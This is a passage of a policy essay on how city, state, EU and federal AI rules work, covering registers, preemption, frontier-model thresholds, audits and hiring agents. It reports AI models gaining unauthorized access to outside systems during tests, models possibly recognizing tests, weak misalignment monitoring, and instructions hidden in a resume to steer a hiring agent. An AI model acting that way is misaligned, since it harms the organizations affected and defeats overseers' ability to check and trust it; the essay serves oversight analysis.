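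### From Amsterdam's register to an EU database

Registers spread further than audits did. The Netherlands launched its national register in December 2022, a little over two years after Amsterdam's. Amsterdam's example influenced the Dutch government, as did pressure to disclose its algorithms after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Scotland built its register on the same technical platform as Amsterdam and Helsinki, according to Peljto and colleagues, who also cite a count of 34 registers in the EU. The United Kingdom went further by making its reporting standard mandatory for central government departments in 2024.

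The EU's AI Act creates a database of high-risk systems that resembles the city registers but has more legal force. A vendor must register a high-risk system before selling it, and a public body must register its use. The EU can impose this duty on any vendor that wants to sell in its market, while New York could regulate only employers.

The database will cover different systems from the ones cities first listed. The Act's high-risk categories include hiring software and systems that assess eligibility for public benefits. A welfare model like Smart Check would probably need an entry, but Amsterdam's parking cars and Helsinki's chatbots probably would not.

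Some scoring systems may escape registration because of the statistical method they use. Peljto and colleagues point out that the European Commission's guidelines give linear and logistic regression as examples of methods that are not AI. A city could use logistic regression to rank welfare applicants for investigation, much as Smart Check did, and argue that it has nothing to register.

The Act does fix two weaknesses of the Dutch entries. Public bodies must summarize the findings of their fundamental rights assessments, so just answering "yes" won't be enough. Vendors must generally upload their instructions for use, which have to state the system's accuracy, the information most often missing from Amsterdam's register. The FactSheets that vendors gave US cities suggest that some of these answers will be vague, however.

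The Act originally set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed December 2, 2027 as the new start date for systems such as hiring and welfare software. On that timetable, outsiders will not see the mandatory entries until about seven years after Amsterdam's voluntary ones.

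### Shenzhen, a city meant to go first

New York and Amsterdam acted on their own initiative, but in China a 2020 central government reform plan listed AI among the fields in which Shenzhen, the technology center in the south, should try new rules first. Shenzhen could already make regulations for its economic zone that depart from national law, a power the national legislature gave it in 1992.

The city passed its AI regulation in August 2022, and it took effect that November. Most of it promotes the industry, for example by encouraging public agencies to use AI. It also lets companies try out low-risk products that no national or local standard covers yet, sets up an ethics committee, and requires officials to supervise AI according to its risk.

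This arrangement has two advantages over the American one. Shenzhen has permission to depart from national law, so a company can't defeat the city's rules just by showing that they differ from it. The central government has also said in advance that it is interested in the result, whereas a city that acts on its own initiative has no higher government waiting for the result.

Shenzhen's regulation was still a poor experiment in accountability. It aims to grow the AI industry, so it will probably be judged by how much the industry grows, and the city has a stake in reporting success. Other governments didn't wait for results. Shanghai passed its own AI regulation in September 2022, and it took effect on October 1, a month before Shenzhen's.

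China's national rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, call for supervision by category and level of risk, as Shenzhen's do. National regulators may have taken the approach from Shenzhen, but they could also have drawn on the EU, which was already working on a risk-based law.

### State limits on cities

In the United States, the most immediate legal threat to a city's AI rules usually comes from its state government. About half of the states limited cities' technology rules, according to the National League of Cities' 2024 review. Texas has since gone further with its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which has been in force since January 2026 and overrides local ordinances, resolutions and rules on the use of AI systems.

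Austin therefore could not pass a version of New York's hiring law today. Austin's restriction on facial recognition is a harder case because it is a local rule on the use of an AI system, but it governs the city's own police. A court might decide that the legislature meant to block only local rules for private companies.

Texas cities can probably still negotiate terms with their vendors, as San Antonio tried to do, because a contract is an agreement between two parties, not a regulation. A council resolution requiring every department to use the same terms would be easier to challenge. Texas cities also don't need an AI ordinance to decline to buy a product.

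### Federal attempts to override local rules

The first major proposal in Congress to override local AI rules, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), would have barred any "State or political subdivision thereof" from enforcing rules on AI or automated decision systems for ten years, with some exceptions. Political subdivisions include cities, so New York would have had to stop enforcing its hiring law.

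The draft moratorium defined an automated decision system as one that issues "a simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". This is almost the same wording as New York City's definition of an automated employment decision tool (AEDT), and one of the closest copies of it. The moratorium would have suspended the city's law, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from the budget bill. It was one of at least two such attempts that failed in Congress that year, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*.

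President Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state or city law.

The order refers to "State AI laws" and never mentions cities. That omission gives cities little protection, because the Justice Department doesn't need an executive order to sue a city. The order suggests arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, and the department could try the same argument against a city ordinance. The argument would be weaker against a city's purchasing rules, since courts generally let a government choose its own terms when it is buying.

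The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) asked Congress for a law that would leave states free to set requirements for their own use of AI, including in procurement and law enforcement, but would not let them "unduly burden" the use of AI for something that is lawful without it. A recruiter can lawfully rank applicants by hand without an audit, so New York's hiring law looks like the kind of rule this would displace.

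Congress has moved toward narrower preemption. A House draft in June would have blocked state or local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23 and not yet law, would preempt only certain duties on the developers of the most advanced models. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the preemption would apply to political subdivisions, such as cities, as well as states, but would preserve rules for deployers, which would include New York's employers.

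In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which existing federal law would preempt conflicting laws like Colorado's original act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

| Measure | Legal effect so far | Does it reach city ordinances? | Does it reach city purchasing? |
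|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 House moratorium | None, since the Senate removed it | Yes, explicitly | Probably not single contracts, but possibly ordinances that make vendors supply documents |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Directs federal agencies only | Not named, though the government could sue a city anyway | Spares "State government procurement", but only in the legislation it calls for |
| White House framework, March 2026 | None, as it is a request to Congress | Not named | Spares a state's own purchasing, without mentioning cities |
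| FTC statement, July 2026 | None, as it is a proposal | Possibly, if an ordinance conflicts with federal law | Unlikely, since a purchase does not regulate the vendor |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | None, as it is a bill | Yes, but only duties on frontier developers | Spares "State procurement", without mentioning cities |

A federal law that exempts a state's purchasing from preemption would probably exempt its cities' purchasing too, because cities get their powers from the state. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the words "or political subdivision" to the exemption. The FRONTIER Act's summary already uses those words to describe the rules the act would preempt.

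Federal pressure has so far had more effect than federal law, and the courts have decided little. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's original AI act, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. xAI's case was still pending in May and could delay the replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

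### Conflicting rules or unfinished experiments?

Businesses complain that they can't follow different AI rules in every place. A company that hires in New York, Chicago and Hartford will soon need an audit for New York and a different notice for each city. The Washington Legal Foundation advises such companies to list every AI tool they use, prepare separate notices and renegotiate their vendor contracts. Large employers can pay lawyers to do this, but it is a burden for small ones. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also argues for uniform standards over a "fifty-state patchwork" in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

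Very few US cities regulate how private companies use AI, although the complaint could apply even more strongly to cities because the country has more than 19,000 municipalities. Registers, purchasing terms and most surveillance ordinances govern the city's own departments, so they add nothing to a national employer's paperwork. The hiring rules differ more than they conflict, and an employer could meet most of them with one detailed notice and a yearly test.

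The argument against a uniform national rule is that it ends local experiments before anyone has the results. If the moratorium had become law in July 2025, New York would have had to stop enforcing its hiring law five months before the State Comptroller showed how little enforcement there had been. Nobody could have found out whether the law works when an agency enforces it properly.

That argument is right about the timing, but it assumes that the experiments will produce results if governments leave them alone. New York's law has been enforceable for more than three years, and researchers still can't tell whether it has reduced discrimination. Another ten years without better data wouldn't change that. Congress could let a local rule continue for a fixed period only if the city collects the audits, measures hiring outcomes and publishes both.

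Trahan has proposed a different compromise for the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that her November revision calls for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. The leading House bill may therefore come to allow more local rules when Democrats take control of the chamber in January.

A floor is easy to apply when rules differ only in degree, as minimum wages do, but would be much harder to apply to hiring software. If Congress adopted Connecticut's notice as the national minimum, a court might have to decide whether New York's audit protects applicants more. Applicants in New York can sometimes read the audit results but may never learn the tool's name, while those in Connecticut will learn the name but not the results. Nobody has measured whether either kind of information helps an applicant get a fair decision.

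## Applying the city mechanisms to general-purpose models and AI agents

Cities wrote most of these rules for software that does one job, such as scoring applicants or reading number plates. A general-purpose model can do many jobs, and an agent (a model connected to tools such as a web browser or email account) can also act on its own conclusions.

A rule that classifies products therefore does not reliably account for what is at stake, as with the housing caseworker's $20 assistant. Developers also update these models often. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, but New York's hiring law accepts an audit that is almost a year old.

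Agents can do harm through their actions as well as through bad scores. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online.

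No employer or city agency was using Claude in those tests, so a rule for deployers would not have applied. The most serious risks from such models can arise inside the company that builds them, before it sells them to anyone. Few cities have such a company to regulate, though OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco.

### Which companies does a rule cover?

Whether New York's hiring law applies depends on how much weight an employer gives a score, which only the employer knows. The main laws on AI developers use numerical thresholds instead.

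| Rule | What brings a company under it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | The weight an employer gives a tool's output | Enforceable since July 2023 |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York State's RAISE Act | The same two thresholds | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
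| EU rules for general-purpose models | Offering such a model in the EU, with extra duties for "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 |

The RAISE Act requires the larger developers to register with the state and publish a safety framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). All developers above the computing threshold must publish reports on their models and notify the state of a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

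The two state laws are deliberately similar. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment as a way to reduce the patchwork of state rules. A federal law could still override both. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has shared a draft bill with Congress that would preempt significant parts of state law.

A computing threshold leaves a company much less room for interpretation than New York City's definition does, because the developer can't avoid it by claiming that customers treat the model's output as only one factor among several. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the state threshold. With 17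 trillion tokens it would need about 1.02 × 10²⁶, and the laws would apply.

But outsiders often can't do this calculation, because leading developers seldom publish the numbers. Neither the RAISE Act nor the state's announcement names the companies it covers. If a company has no published safety framework, outsiders therefore might not be able to tell whether it is breaking the law or isn't covered, as with a missing hiring audit. However, only a few companies train models on this scale, so the state can write to each of them and ask.

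Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by its capabilities, as a general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This would include a capable model trained with little computing power. But someone would have to keep running the tests, and a company near the boundary could dispute them. The EU combines the two approaches. The Commission can designate a model below its computing threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses none.

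None of these thresholds depends on what customers do with a model. A city that wants to regulate uses in hiring or benefits would still have to define those uses itself.

### Auditing the developers

Outside evaluators of frontier models have had the same trouble getting access as New York's hiring auditors. Brundage and colleagues report that in December 2025 most evaluators could only query a model and read its answers, like ordinary users. Developers decided which evaluators got access and sometimes paid them.

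Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors verify developers' safety claims using confidential information, including interviews with staff. The audits would cover the whole company, since a model can cause harm while only the developer is using it, or after someone steals it. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance:

- The lowest matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI generally.
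- Level two gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- Levels three and four are not yet feasible. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

The proposal would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and make people wait before moving between jobs at an auditor and a developer. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. New York's hiring law has none of these safeguards except a ban on auditors having a financial interest in the employer or vendor. Some contributors to the proposal work for organizations that already do such assessments, so they have a stake in it, but the independence rules would constrain those organizations too.

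METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has come closest to this kind of audit in several reviews of Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on its own models' risks. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety filter for chemical and biological risks that it had previously missed.

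That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their judgment rested partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

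The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. So an audit can be critical even when the company controls its publication, but readers depend on the company to allow it. In New York, by contrast, an employer breaks the law if it hides a bad audit of a tool it is using.

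Anthropic has since given METR more access. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff began using Anthropic's internal systems in October on nearly the same terms as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic gave up its veto over their risk analysis. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

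Deeper access can make an auditor better informed without giving the public much more to check. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of that on trust. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. Auditors of hiring tools could do the same when a vendor withholds data.

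Outside review can also help by making a company look through its own records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins like the ones described above and found three. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while collecting material for METR, and these contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic might not have found it without the outside review.

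### What can a register entry describe?

A city that gives its staff a general-purpose assistant could write one entry for the product in its algorithm register or a separate entry for each important use.

| Field | Entry for the assistant | Entry for one use |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Drafting, summarizing and research | Summarizing applications for emergency housing and suggesting which are urgent |
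| Data | Whatever staff type or upload | Income, health and family details from the application |
| People affected | Potentially every resident | Everyone who applies for emergency housing |
| Accuracy | No single figure | How often the assistant ranks an urgent case too low, from a sample |
| Human control | Depends on the employee | A caseworker reads the full application before deciding |

Everything in the middle column could be true, but a housing applicant would learn almost nothing from it. The right-hand column is far more useful but takes more work. A city with thousands of employees could not register every use, so it would have to limit these entries to uses that affect someone's rights, benefits or safety. The city would also miss uses that employees didn't report, though it could use the assistant's logs to find some of them.

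An agent's register entry should also list its permissions: which records it can read, which it can change, how much it can spend, and which actions need an employee's approval. Two agents built on the same model can pose very different risks if one can only draft a payment and the other can send it. The city controls these permissions, so it can describe them accurately even when the developer discloses little about the model.

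Cities will probably learn little from the states' records of safety incidents. Reports under the RAISE Act are exempt from New York's public records law. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sharing them confidentially among states through a platform that financial regulators already use. A city that runs agents on an affected model would have good reason to ask for the reports too.

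### Buying from the leading labs

A city that buys 2,000 subscriptions at $20 a month spends $480,000 a year. That is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company just above the RAISE Act's $500 million threshold, and the leading labs earn far more. No lab will change how it trains a model for a customer of that size. Employees who buy subscriptions below the purchasing threshold have even less influence.

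A city has a better chance of getting terms that a lab could offer every customer at little extra cost, such as advance notice of model changes, time to test the new version before the lab retires the old one, and a complete log of an agent's actions. It can also insist on being able to turn off particular tools. These terms would let the city notice problems and limit the damage, though they wouldn't make the model safer.

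Brundage and colleagues want governments to require independent frontier audits when they buy AI, with stricter demands in fields such as health and defense. They also suggest requiring developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. One audit could serve every customer, instead of six cities each demanding a different test. It would also help cities that buy from smaller vendors. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a product built on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

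If no leading lab has a suitable audit, a city that wants the best model would have to drop its demand for one. Often the city could keep the demand and choose a less capable model, because tasks like summarizing a planning meeting don't require the best. Cities probably have more bargaining power when buying models for ordinary office work than for tasks that only two or three companies' models can do.

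A city can also test the model for itself. Cen and Alur point out that an auditor who only sends queries and observes the answers can reuse the same test even if the developer changes how it trains the system. The housing department could keep several hundred old applications, with the correct priority for each, and run them through every new version. This would fairly reliably detect a rise in the error rate from 5 to 10 percent, and the lab would only have to tell the city when the model changes.

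### Who could approve a model before release?

A city council can decide whether its police may use a drone, but it has no way to judge whether a new frontier model is safe to release. Government institutes in the UK and the United States have tested some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed problems these tests found. Such testing needs specialist staff and the developers' cooperation. The federal government is not pressing developers hard. President Trump signed an agreement in late September that largely lets the companies regulate themselves, according to the Associated Press's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

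Specialists also lack a reliable test for the worst risks. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. A good score may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on that test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a related limitation that the company's models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

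With tests this weak, the outcome depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Nearly every model will pass if the regulator presumes it is safe until a test shows otherwise, and almost none will if the regulator presumes danger until the developer proves safety. Elected officials should choose between these presumptions, but officials in a single city should not make a choice that affects users everywhere.

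A trial like Amsterdam's pilot of its welfare model would not settle the matter either. Amsterdam could limit the harm from a wrong flag while it collected evidence, but a trial of a model that might break into other systems could cause the harm it was meant to detect, as Anthropic's tests did.

City councils could still approve what agents may do in their own departments. For example, a council might let an agent read residents' service requests and draft replies, but require a second vote before it could close requests or pay claims. Councils understand how to delegate authority, so they could make this decision without judging the model's inner workings. They would have to review it when the model changed substantially, because a more capable model might be able to do new things with the same permissions.

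### A hiring agent under New York's law

An employer in New York City asks an agent to fill several accounting jobs. The agent searches a database of professional profiles, invites people to apply, interviews them by chat, ranks them, and gives the recruiter a shortlist.

New York's definition of an AEDT covers only part of this. It excludes the search, because the people in the database have not yet applied. The interview may count if it produces a score or recommendation, but the employer could argue that a written summary is not a "simplified output". The ranking counts, so the employer needs an audit unless the recruiter gives the ranking too little weight to meet DCWP's tests.

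Suppose the database contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women who are equally suitable, and everyone the agent invites applies.

| Stage | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Shortlisted after applying | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Whole process | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 0.50 |

The required audit would start with the applicants and report a ratio of 1.0, although a suitable woman had half a man's chance of reaching the shortlist. It would detect bias in the ranking itself. If the agent had shortlisted only 12 of the 100 women, the published ratio would have been 0.60.

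Updates create another gap, because an audit can combine results from different versions of an agent. Suppose the first version shortlists 30 percent of both men and women, and a version released six months later shortlists 30 percent of men and 18 percent of women. If equal numbers apply in each period, the combined rate for women is 24 percent and the impact ratio is 0.80, which is the four-fifths threshold. The current version's ratio is only 0.60. Separating the results by version would reveal this, but the law doesn't require auditors to do so.

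Selection rates would not reveal some of the other things an agent might do. It might contact an applicant's current employer for a reference, search for information about her health, or follow instructions that another applicant had hidden in his resume. It might also ask two applicants quite different questions and then compare their answers as if the interviews had been the same. An auditor would need the agent's logs to find any of this. The auditor could also submit pairs of fictional applications that were identical except for details suggesting sex or race. This would isolate the agent's own bias, and the auditor could repeat the test after each update.

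The laws on frontier developers don't fill these gaps either. The RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and a biased shortlist falls far below that threshold. The city could close some of the gaps by extending its definition to searches for candidates and requiring employers to keep the agent's logs.

### Does any of this apply to loss of control?

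The New York City Council held a hearing called "Examining the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence" on October 5, 2026. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, told the Council it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs". Former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also scheduled to testify. The hearing lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*.

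Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta emphasized their companies' work on safety at the New York City Council hearing but could not quantify the worst-case risk (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). SpaceXAI had responded to a subpoena but was not expected to send anyone, Chen (2026) reported that morning in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. The Council could question the companies in public even though it had little power to regulate how they build their models.

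Someone worried about loss of control could reasonably object that the city cases offer no help with it. Discrimination by deployers happens many times, can be measured statistically, and can be corrected for the next applicant. A model that escaped its developer's control might do irreversible damage the first time. Auditors would have no earlier cases from which to calculate a ratio, and the model might pass every audit beforehand. Years of experience with hiring software would not show auditors which test could detect such a model.

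That objection is correct about the tests, but an oversight system can also fail for reasons largely unrelated to the kind of harm. The public may not know whom a rule covers, the auditor may depend on the company for access, and the enforcer may be short of staff or have other priorities. The first two problems already affect frontier AI, as the computing thresholds and METR's reviews show.

The third may be starting too. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the state office overseeing the RAISE Act got its first full-time employee in September 2026. *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (StateScoop, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced a unit in November to enforce state AI laws. The unit also covers privacy, online scams and cybersecurity, according to *Here’s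 What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026). Frontier safety could get less attention than cases with more complainants, as the hiring law did at DCWP. It is too early to tell because the RAISE Act is not yet in force.

The state has some advantages over DCWP. It has far fewer companies to watch, and they must register and report serious incidents. But a 72-hour reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. Anthropic found the January break-in seven months later, and since the company reported no injuries, the incident might not have met the act's definition of a critical safety incident anyway.

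These problems would still need fixing even with better tests. New York's hiring auditors had an agreed formula, and the law still produced few audits and no known fines. Auditors of frontier models depend on companies in a similar way, but they don't yet have an agreed formula for the risk that worries Coxon most.
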